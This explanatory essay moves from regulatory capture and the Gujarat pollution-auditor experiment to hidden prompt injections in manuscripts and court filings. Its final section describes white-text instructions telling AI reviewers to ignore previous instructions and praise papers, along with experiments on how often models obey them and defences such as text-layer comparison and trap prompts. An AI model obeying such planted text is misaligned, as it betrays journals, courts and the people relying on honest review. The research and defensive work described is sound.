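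Weakening a rule may also improve it. If a manufacturer shows that a limit is technically impossible to meet, the agency should change it, and the study can't distinguish such corrections from concessions. It also shows who took part but doesn't establish that the volume of paper drove the others away. Publicity seems to affect participation too. Public-interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments on the 12 rules that major newspapers covered and 1.4 on the rest, although much of the coverage came after the comments. These rules may also be an extreme case. In an earlier study of 40 rules from four agencies, which Wagner and colleagues cite, business filed 57% of the comments.

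The study therefore gives strong evidence that one side supplied most of the record, but weaker evidence that this made the rules worse. Under the working test for capture, it documents the influence well but not the conflict with the agency's mandate.

### Four remedies and their critics

Wagner's simplest remedy is to filter what people submit. Agencies could impose page limits, as appeals courts do, and require commenters to verify their data. She would also have agencies record every *ex parte communication*, a message from one side that the others can't see or answer. Most of these contacts happen before the EPA publishes a proposal, when it doesn't have to log them.

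Another remedy is to appoint someone, such as an ombudsman, an expert panel or a publicly funded advocate, to speak for absent groups. The theory of advocates supports this, since an advocate has a reason to look for facts the other side left out. Wagner admits it would be hard to judge whether an appointed advocate was doing a good job.

She also proposes that a small team inside the agency write a first draft from the statute alone, without contact with stakeholders, political appointees or the agency's lawyers. Outside experts with no stake would review the draft, and the agency would publish it. Officials could depart from it, but they would have to explain why. The public could then compare the final rule with a readable first draft.

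Wagner's most ambitious proposal would tie court review to the balance of participation. If many kinds of groups had taken part, judges would largely defer to the agency. If one side had dominated and then sued, judges would presume against that side. If the challenger came from a group that had lacked the money or expertise to take part fully, judges would examine the rule closely. Wagner suggests that imbalance might begin at a ratio of four, ten or even 25 to one. In the air toxics study, industry comments outnumbered those from public-interest groups by about 20 to one, which would count as imbalanced under the first two thresholds but not the third.

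Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, responds as a public-interest environmental lawyer. He accepts the diagnosis but would start by managing proceedings better, much as trial judges narrow a case before it is heard. He likes paid representation because American states already have experience with it. States such as Michigan and Wisconsin help fund the lawyers and expert witnesses of consumer and environmental groups in utility cases. He thinks the change to court review would take many years. He dismisses the isolated drafting team with "Oh, come on", because he doesn't believe that neutral experts exist and the team would answer to almost nobody. He also notes that groups with little money can find rich allies, as when nuclear and gas companies sided with environmentalists on stronger pollution rules for coal plants.

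*Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner's 2012 follow-up on the same 90 rules, gives another reason to doubt the court-based remedy. Courts reviewed only 8% of the rules. Public-interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought, but in most of them the EPA had not issued a corrected rule by the time she wrote. Wagner suggests that court review may even help industry on balance, because the threat of a long lawsuit most benefits those who can afford to make it often.

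In *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016), Tai objects to shielding agencies from industry. Firms have information that regulators need, and they pay to produce more when it might change a rule. If page limits or drafting rules in private reduce their influence, they have less reason to investigate. Tai would instead start with a policy that is too strict and let industry argue it down. In 1984, for example, Congress wrote default rules into a hazardous waste law, to take effect if the EPA missed its deadlines. Tai reports that in this case and two from financial regulation, a stricter starting point led to more information from industry and a final policy further from what industry wanted.

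Wagner agrees in her reply, *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, that incentives matter, but she doubts that agencies would get useful information. For example, industry's estimates of what a rule will cost can be far too high. She cites a review of 12 regulations in which the early estimates were at least double the actual cost in 11 cases. Estimates for a 1974 workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, exceeded $1 billion, but a later survey put the cost at $228 million to $278 million. A firm facing a strict proposal might also overwhelm the agency with data, lobby Congress or go to court.

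Their disagreement is largely about how difficult it is for an agency to check what a firm tells it. Tai's method works well when the agency can verify the firm's claims, because a firm that wants a looser limit then has to produce real evidence. When checking is difficult, the same method rewards plausible exaggeration. The two approaches can also be combined, so that a strict starting point gives a firm a reason to submit evidence and a page limit encourages it to choose only the best.

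### When an AI reads the docket

Reading a docket takes much less work than it did when this debate began. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that agencies could use AI to process comments, while courts, Congress and the public use it to question the resulting records. Caputo cites the EPA's recent revision of its limit on fine particles in the air, which changed one number but took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. Federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, though that figure covers all kinds of work. Caputo thinks current systems for search, summary and classification could support his scheme, provided agencies test them for each kind of task.

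AI agents could be most useful to the groups that used to drop out. An agent could read all 223 pages of the tank rule in minutes, list the inspection requirements and point out that a yearly look at the seal is a weak safeguard. It could also draft a comment, which would preserve the group's right to go to court. Wagner's argument depends on opponents leaving because they lack the resources to keep up, and such an agent would reduce the resources they need to stay.

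Wagner and colleagues first tried to compare the commenters' requests with the final rules, but there was too much material for their budget. Researchers could also now replace the study's weakest assumption with data by having a language model read the original comments and identify who asked for each change, with people checking a sample of its work.

But an AI that never tires of reading still depends on whoever supplied the record. If it had accepted the same share of requests from each side in the air toxics study, it would still have weakened the rules far more often than it strengthened them. It also couldn't have known what was said in a phone call that nobody wrote down, or how a chemical plant performed if only the plant's owner had measured it.

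AI also makes technical objections cheaper to write. Until now, a firm had to pay engineers and lawyers to write each one, which was one of the few limits on how much it filed. With a language model, it can produce hundreds of distinct objections for very little money, and under current law the agency must answer every significant one. Opponents can do the same, but they still lack the firm's inside knowledge.

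Checking claims, rather than reading them, then becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the residents' agent can read any report the factory files, but the residents can afford laboratory or engineering tests of only ten claims a quarter. They can test half the claims if the factory makes 20, but only one in 200 if it makes 2,000, and then a false claim will probably go undetected. The agent can help by choosing the most suspicious claims to test, but its choice depends partly on how well the factory has written them.

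How an agent summarises comments also affects who gains from volume. If it reports how often each point appears, a firm can gain by repeating itself. If it groups the comments by issue and considers each issue once, repetition no longer helps, but there is still an advantage for the side that raises the most separate issues, which in the air toxics rules was industry.

Caputo proposes legal safeguards for the AI tools. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and some model updates would require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their tools. To detect information capture, an audit would have to test the tool on lopsided dockets. An auditor could give the tool a balanced set of comments, add several hundred pages from one side that contain no new evidence, and see whether its recommendation changes.

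## Who picks and pays the monitor: pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories often choose and pay the private auditors who take measurements on site to check their emissions claims. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories no longer do either, in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In every audit market they knew of at the time, the audited party hired its own auditor.

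### Readings just under the limit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the board. A plant that submits no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

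The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors competed on price. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about $800. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the scheme because the board wasn't following up on the reports.

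Under the old system, the auditors' readings for suspended particles, such as dust and soot, clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests fabrication. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. 73% of readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, and only 7% exceeded it. This doesn't prove that the auditors lied, because plants might have cut emissions just enough to meet the limit, or industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants already met.

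If either explanation were right, independent measurements would show the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues tested this with *back-checks*, in which another team repeats a sample of a monitor's work. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in the narrow band under the limit, and 59% exceeded the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who hasn't measured anything can't know that a plant is very clean, and guessing a figure just under the limit takes little effort and is unlikely to attract attention.

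Plants knew the audit dates in advance but not the back-check dates, so some may have run more cleanly for the auditor's visit. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but it doesn't easily explain the tight cluster or why audit fees were too low to pay for the laboratory work.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240, the control plants, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

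- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, without warning. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
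- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants. These visits didn't affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems. The figures below for all pollutants follow from the regression estimates.

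| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

The gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found, so some false reporting continued.

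The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, and didn't just attract more honest auditors. Nine of the 42 firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new one.

### Cleaner water at the worst plants

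About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, almost seven times the legal limit of 30.

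Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the result as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which hides this difference.

The evidence on emissions is also weaker than the evidence on honesty. The researchers left out plants that were also in a separate experiment on inspections, so the comparison covers at most 236 plants. A few very dirty control plants account for much of the effect, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The researchers think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before and other samples from them were far above average.

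The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Plants moderately over the limit changed little, while the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. This was probably because a truthful report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. When the board's inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. If the board had never punished anyone, better audits would probably have changed nothing at the plants.

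The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost society $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions, and their estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

### Which part did the work

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't have tested the parts separately and still obtained meaningful estimates. They also argue that some parts would fail alone:

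- An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the readings.
- An auditor who faces back-checks but still depends on plants for work has a reason to stay lenient, because leniency gets it hired again.
- An auditor whom the regulator assigns at random, but who earns too little to pay for laboratory tests, will still skip them.

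The higher fee alone can't explain the improvement. On average, auditors earned about $420 more per audit under the new system, but doing the work properly added about $520 to their costs. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit and expected no consequences would usually have made more money by taking the fee and making up the numbers.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, as one would expect if the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the control plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also explained the bonus by showing auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, so the jump may partly reflect that feedback.

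There is weaker evidence that back-checks matter on their own. During the surprise visits to control plants, audit firms that had recently been back-checked at one plant began to report more accurately at other control plants, where they had probably assumed that nobody would check. A recent back-check made no difference at plants in the new system, where auditors already expected checks.

These uncertainties matter because governments have copied some parts of the package more than others. In March 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditor nor the board can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's account of the reform and *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, a funder of the experiment, both emphasise random assignment and the fixed fee. The national Environment Audit Rules, which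 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, also require random assignment. They forbid auditors to take gifts from a plant or to audit one whose environmental impact assessment they prepared, and leave the audit fee to later guidelines. The experiment didn't test random assignment and fixed fees without regular back-checks, though such a scheme might still work.

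### Random auditors, targeted inspections

Random selection worked less well in the team's other experiment, which ran at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on the board's own inspections at 960 plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants, and the board had to assign the extra visits at random. According to the paper's supplement, the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant was in, so they had no reason to treat the extra inspections differently.

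Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When the board chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers fitted a model of these choices to the experiment's data. In their simulations, inspections that the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the model, but the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

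Suppose ten of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can visit 20. If it picks plants at random, it will find two of the ten on average. If it visits the 20 plants it most suspects, and those include six of the extreme polluters, it will find six.

The two experiments are compatible because they randomised different decisions. In the audit experiment, auditors were assigned to plants at random, so plants could no longer get favourable reports by choosing their auditors. The inspection experiment randomised which plants to visit, so the regulator could no longer choose visits to find the worst offenders. Randomising a decision helps when the monitored party would otherwise control it, but can do harm when the monitor would otherwise use its own knowledge to make it.

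Targeting can miss polluters that are good at looking clean. In the example, the other four extreme polluters may have escaped suspicion this way, and a regulator that visits only suspects might never inspect them. Duflo and colleagues found that the board's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator could use most of its visits on suspects and keep a few random ones to find out what its suspicions miss. The audit back-checks had a similar purpose. They needed to make every false reading risky, even if they didn't find the dirtiest plants.

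### Fresh eyes and old ties

Gujarat's old rules required plants to change audit firms after three years, yet the reports were still badly wrong. Changing the auditor does little if the plant also picks and pays the next one. But rotation might help where the monitored party doesn't pick or pay the monitor, as with government inspectors.

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used records of restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. The obvious explanation is that inspectors go easy on people they know, but they might also pay less attention on later visits, or restaurants might learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix that first. For example, if a restaurant keeps its refrigerators clean because its usual inspector always checks them, a replacement who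 looks behind the stove may find something new.

Jin and Lee ruled out regulatory capture and the possibility that officials were sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. They concluded that restaurants were adapting to each inspector's standards and preferences, and that inspectors were more attentive on a first visit. After they adjusted for differences in what inspectors look for, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute this difference mainly to attention.

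Another study by the same economists, Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, makes the attention explanation more plausible. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations, and the inspectors then detected 11% more violations. A checklist doesn't make an inspector less friendly with the owner, so inspectors must have been missing a fair number of problems through inattention. An earlier version of Jin and Lee's rotation paper also reports a larger gap when the previous inspector had visited more often. That result fits either explanation, because boredom and friendship can both grow with each visit.

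Ties may matter more when private companies do the monitoring. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when their team had visited the supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, as one would expect if auditors wanted to please whoever paid them. Less experienced or less trained teams found fewer violations too, so skill mattered as well as loyalty. Teams that returned to a supplier may have become less attentive or more friendly with it. The study did not assign these conditions at random, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat experiment.

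The best remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is inattention, a checklist may do as much good as a new inspector while keeping what the old one has learned, but it won't help much if the problem is friendship. Rotation also has a drawback when a monitor needs time to understand what it is checking. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, might keep an assignment for longer than a year. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened oversight of auditors after a run of accounting scandals, didn't include it.

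### What each measure assumes about the monitor

Random assignment and central payment break the link between a favourable report and the next contract. This helps when the monitor wants future business, but it offers little protection against a monitor that is careless or lenient for reasons unrelated to money. The plant can still offer a bribe, although it can no longer choose an auditor known to accept one.

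Back-checks deter a monitor only if it knows they happen and has something to lose by being found out, such as a bonus or its certificate. As in Tirole's model of a supervisor, a monitor with more to lose needs a larger bribe to stay silent. Somebody also has to be able to repeat the measurement independently, and soon, because pollution changes from day to day. Where nobody can, a principal could secretly introduce a fault and see whether the monitor reports it, an idea Duflo and colleagues take from a theoretical paper by Rahman. The checkers have to stay honest too, and the researchers warn that over more than two years the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

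Rotation is meant to keep familiarity from making a monitor worse. Someone who keeps returning to the same plant may form ties with the people there or stop noticing what they see every time, and a newcomer has neither problem. But repeated visits also teach the plant what the monitor looks for, even if the monitor stays impartial and attentive. Rotation solves that problem only if the newcomer looks for different things, because otherwise the plant can prepare as it did before.

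## Hidden instructions in research papers and court filings

Researchers who submit a paper to a journal can hide instructions in the text, and if a reviewer gives the paper to an AI, the AI may follow them. The plants in Gujarat could influence their auditors because they chose and paid them, but researchers usually can't choose or pay their reviewers, and often don't know who the reviewers are. People have also tried hiding instructions in court filings.

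In peer review, the journal is the principal, the reviewer is the monitor and the author is the monitored party. A reviewer who uploads the paper to a chatbot delegates monitoring to an AI, sometimes without telling the journal. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

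### The page and the text layer

A PDF stores a document's characters along with instructions for drawing them, such as their colour, size and position. A human reviewer sees only the drawn page, where white text on a white background is invisible. Software that extracts the text ignores its colour and size, so the model receives the hidden text in the same form as the rest of the paper.

Some tools read an image of the page instead of its text. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) hid test lines in a document and checked which tools picked them up. ChatGPT read both white text and tiny text. Google's Gemini chat service read neither, apparently because it used an image of the page. Software from the AI company Mistral read the hidden lines in the PDF but missed them in an image. These products may have changed since 2025.

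Journals could use this difference to find hidden text. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, proposes extracting the text layer, running text recognition on an image of the same page and comparing the results. That should also expose a subtler trick from Li and colleagues' experiments, where the page shows something harmless, such as a copyright notice, while the text layer contains an instruction. Text recognition makes mistakes, particularly with equations, so a person would still need to check the mismatches.

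### From eighteen preprints to a retraction

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, repeated the search and found 18, all on the preprint server arXiv. Ten told the model to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts matched word for word, which suggests authors had copied them from one another.

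Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or among published papers, but he treats his count of 18 as a minimum. A hidden prompt is most useful while a paper is under review, and most submission systems are closed to the public. If authors delete the prompt before posting the paper, the public version contains no evidence of it.

By November 2026, a journal had published a paper containing a hidden prompt. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted the paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reported that five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China wrote the paper, which appeared in October. The hidden prompt told AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions, write a positive review and avoid mentioning anything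 negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, noticed the text and warned about it on LinkedIn. She blamed reviewers who don't read papers, authors who game the system, and publishers that leave steps such as final copyediting to machines.

Taylor & Francis said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised manuscript in white one-point type. The prompt could have helped them only if a reviewer or editor gave that version to an AI.

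Retraction Watch also describes a preprint with an instruction inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but ultimately good review, which would look less suspicious than pure praise. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found it by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The journal version doesn't contain the text, so someone who checked only published articles would have missed it.

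### Why the early experiments disagree

In 2025 several teams tested whether such prompts work, and their answers ranged from hardly at all to almost always.

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) took a prompt from the real preprints and hid it in two papers that ICLR, a large AI conference, had rejected. OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times with the prompt and five times without it. With the prompt, the average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o already scored both papers highly without the prompt, which left little room for improvement. The team then wrote its own prompts and tested them on 26 rejected papers. These prompts generally misled GPT-4o, and they also worked on models from Google and Anthropic.

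Keuper ran a much larger test on 1,000 ICLR submissions and ten models. He added a sentence that called the paper really good and asked for high scores, and in another round the opposite sentence, which called it really bad. The table shows how often four of the models gave a score of 6 or more, at least a borderline acceptance on ICLR's scale. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

| Model | No added sentence | Favourable sentence | Hostile sentence |
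|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The favourable sentence barely changed Mistral's results because they were already at 99%, not because the model was robust. The hostile sentence took them to zero, so an added sentence could completely control the model's verdict. The same may have been true of GPT-4o in the test by Collu and colleagues.

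Llama's scores hardly changed in either direction. But in 56% of its reviews, it gave scores that don't exist on the conference's scale, and Keuper found the same pattern in the other models that resisted. He speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, this kind of robustness doesn't help a reviewer, who needs a model that follows the review form.

Keuper's experiment may exaggerate the risk because he put the sentence directly before the paper, in the same message, where the model could easily mistake it for a comment from the reviewer. A sentence hidden inside the paper gives the model more reason to suspect that the author wrote it.

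In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. A general demand for a positive review raised the average score only from 6.86 to 7.21. A prompt aimed directly at the score produced a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, although the model had never given a 10 without it. On the older GPT-4o-mini, the same prompt produced a 10 in nearly 57% of cases. Another prompt, meant to limit criticism, got GPT-5-mini to list only one weakness in 30% of reviews and GPT-4o-mini in up to 81%.

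Testing the same model, GPT-5-mini, Zhu and colleagues found that hidden prompts raised scores by about a third of a point, while Keuper found that they raised acceptances from 54% to 100%. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. If a hidden prompt moves a paper from 5 to 6, Keuper counts a rejection that became an acceptance, while Zhu and colleagues record a rise of one point. The studies also worded their prompts differently, and their results show that wording can matter a great deal.

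The reviewer's instructions to the model also affect the review. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical and gave it reference papers for each score, it gave half of the ICLR papers an 8, even without a hidden prompt. When they told it to act as an especially tough reviewer, it gave only 7% an 8. In a small test, Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

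Tomorrow's Publisher describes an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* that simulated medical peer review with three AI systems. In some conditions, hidden instructions raised the share of recommendations to accept from zero to nearly 100%. Telling the models to review more strictly didn't consistently prevent this. The hidden instructions also made the models worse at finding scientific flaws, so a journal that ignored the recommendations and used only the criticisms would still have received a worse review.

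Overly generous AI reviews are a problem even without hidden text. Zhu and colleagues set a cut-off that at least 95% of the accepted ICLR papers had reached in human reviews. GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected papers at or above it. This leniency does not meet the working test for capture, because no particular author caused it. But a journal that relied on those scores would have accepted nearly every paper.

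### Resistance varies by developer

Most of the models in those experiments are now old. Li and colleagues ran a newer test in May 2026, with 12 models and 898 papers from three conference rounds. They hid one widely reported instruction in each paper. For each model, they counted how many papers that scored below 8 without the instruction rose to 8 or more with it. The ranges below cover the three rounds.

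| Model | Release | Low-scored papers that rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65–71% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026, but Google's small models didn't improve over the 11 months between the first and last in the table. A journal therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer.

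These percentages exclude papers that already scored 8 or more. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the hidden line lifted about 8% of all papers in that round to 8 or more. In the NeurIPS round, it scored 44% of papers below 8, and the hidden line lifted about 29% of all papers to 8 or more. GPT-5.4 scores papers more harshly, so its low-scored papers may have needed a larger increase to reach 8. That can't explain all of its resistance, however, because the hidden line raised its score by any amount in only 7% to 13% of cases.

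A model that mostly resists one well-known hidden instruction may still follow others. When Li and colleagues tried different wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker ones had much less effect than the original, while the strongest controlled the outcome almost completely. They didn't repeat this test on GPT-5.4, which may have learned to recognise the usual phrases. AI companies have released stronger models since May, and journals would need to test those too.

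### A second reviewer who never saw the prompt

Another possible defence is to change how the reviewing system works. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from Sakana AI, tested four AI reviewing systems by hiding instructions in 50 rejected papers. In one system, the AI Reviewer, several AI reviewers first read the paper, and a meta-reviewer then combines their reviews without receiving the hidden instructions.

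Teo and colleagues measured the damage by recording each system's own score, where it gave one, and also by having GPT-4.1 estimate a score from the written review.

| System | Own score, before and after | Estimated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's system | 6.44 → 6.70 | 7.30 → 8.00 |
| AI Reviewer | 6.68 → 8.00 | 7.16 → 7.88 |
| AgentReview | 5.68 → 6.11 | 5.51 → 7.19 |
| LLM-Review | none given | 6.88 → 9.30 |

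The AI Reviewer's estimated score rose by only 0.72. Teo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the meta-reviewer, and the system's review form, which has a section on limitations that the hidden text didn't target. But the AI Reviewer's own score rose by 1.32, more than that of any other system that gave one. Even if the meta-reviewer never sees the command, it still reads reviews that the command has distorted. Researchers could measure how much the meta-reviewer helps by running the same system with and without it. It might help more if one of the first-stage reviewers read only images of the pages, because the meta-reviewer would then receive conflicting reviews.

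Sakana's own system had the smallest average changes, but Teo and colleagues found that the injected text strongly influenced all four systems. Sakana's system noticed the text in eight of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations, which presumably lowered their scores and partly offset the gains on other papers. An average rise of 0.7 could result, for example, if 42 papers gained 1.6 points each and eight lost four points each. The team thinks the system noticed the text partly because it received each paper as both text and images, and the instruction appeared only in the text.

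Eight in 50 is a poor detection rate if the journal wants to protect every verdict. It may still deter authors if those who get caught lose a lot.

A system that removed all hidden text could still be influenced in other ways. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, a June 2026 paper, argues that authors can game AI peer review just by changing how they present their work.

### Penalties for authors and traps for reviewers

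Research institutions have begun to set penalties. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. New guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

Lin would generally call hidden prompts a "questionable research practice" rather than misconduct, a term US research agencies reserve for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Some authors may also have copied a prompt without much thought. He accepts that institutions may judge a case more severely if they can prove that the authors intended to deceive and that the deception affected an editorial decision, but both are hard to prove. A rule against concealed, self-serving text is easier to enforce because an editor only has to find the text and read it.

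One author defended the hidden instructions in the 2025 preprints as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI. Lin doesn't accept this. A genuine trap for these reviewers would tell the AI to do something harmless or obviously wrong, such as reviewing a completely different paper. An instruction to praise the paper helps its author, and a favourable review does little to show that an AI wrote it.

Conference organisers can also hide instructions in papers to detect reviews written by AI. Teachers already do something similar when they hide an instruction to mention a banana in an essay assignment, then check the essays for bananas. Lin suggests that journals hide an instruction to use a letter from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary one. The editor can then search the submitted reviews for that letter. The instruction doesn't favour or harm the paper, and a reviewer is very unlikely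 to type the letter by accident.

Software that detects AI writing by its style is far less reliable. Collu and colleagues mention one detector that wrongly flags more than 20% of human-written reviews as AI-written.

A hidden trap catches only reviewers whose AI reads the text layer and follows the instruction hidden there, so it misses those whose tool works from images. It would stop working if AI companies solved prompt injection. It could still deter reviewers the way back-checks deterred auditors in Gujarat, as long as reviewers know that some papers contain a trap but not which ones.

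Organisers also need to make clear what they forbid. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. He considers an outright ban impractical and prefers the approach of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Since its 2026 conference, the association has added an official AI review to the human reviews of every paper. The AI gives no score, which removes the easiest target for a hidden prompt. The organisers also know which tool read the paper, so they can test and protect that tool.

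### A message to the court's software

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned in 2025 that hidden instructions could also work on courts that use AI to summarise briefs. The technology news site Techdirt quotes his warning at length in *prompt injection*, a collection of its articles. Schlegel thought they could bias a summary, distort a check of whether a filing follows the rules, or influence how a court sorts its cases. He was most concerned that one side could "deliver guidance to the court's tool that the judge never sees".

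Some lawyers tested AI models with hidden text. Techdirt reports that some models quickly pointed it out, but others didn't. Earlier in 2026, a labour court in Brazil caught lawyers who had hidden instructions in a filing, and they had to pay a fine.

In a Connecticut Superior Court case, a man representing himself asked for a default, a ruling against the defendant for failing to take a required step, and the chief clerk refused. On July 24, 2026, he filed another motion with tiny white text under the heading and at the end. According to the court's order, which Techdirt quotes, the text was an instruction to any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

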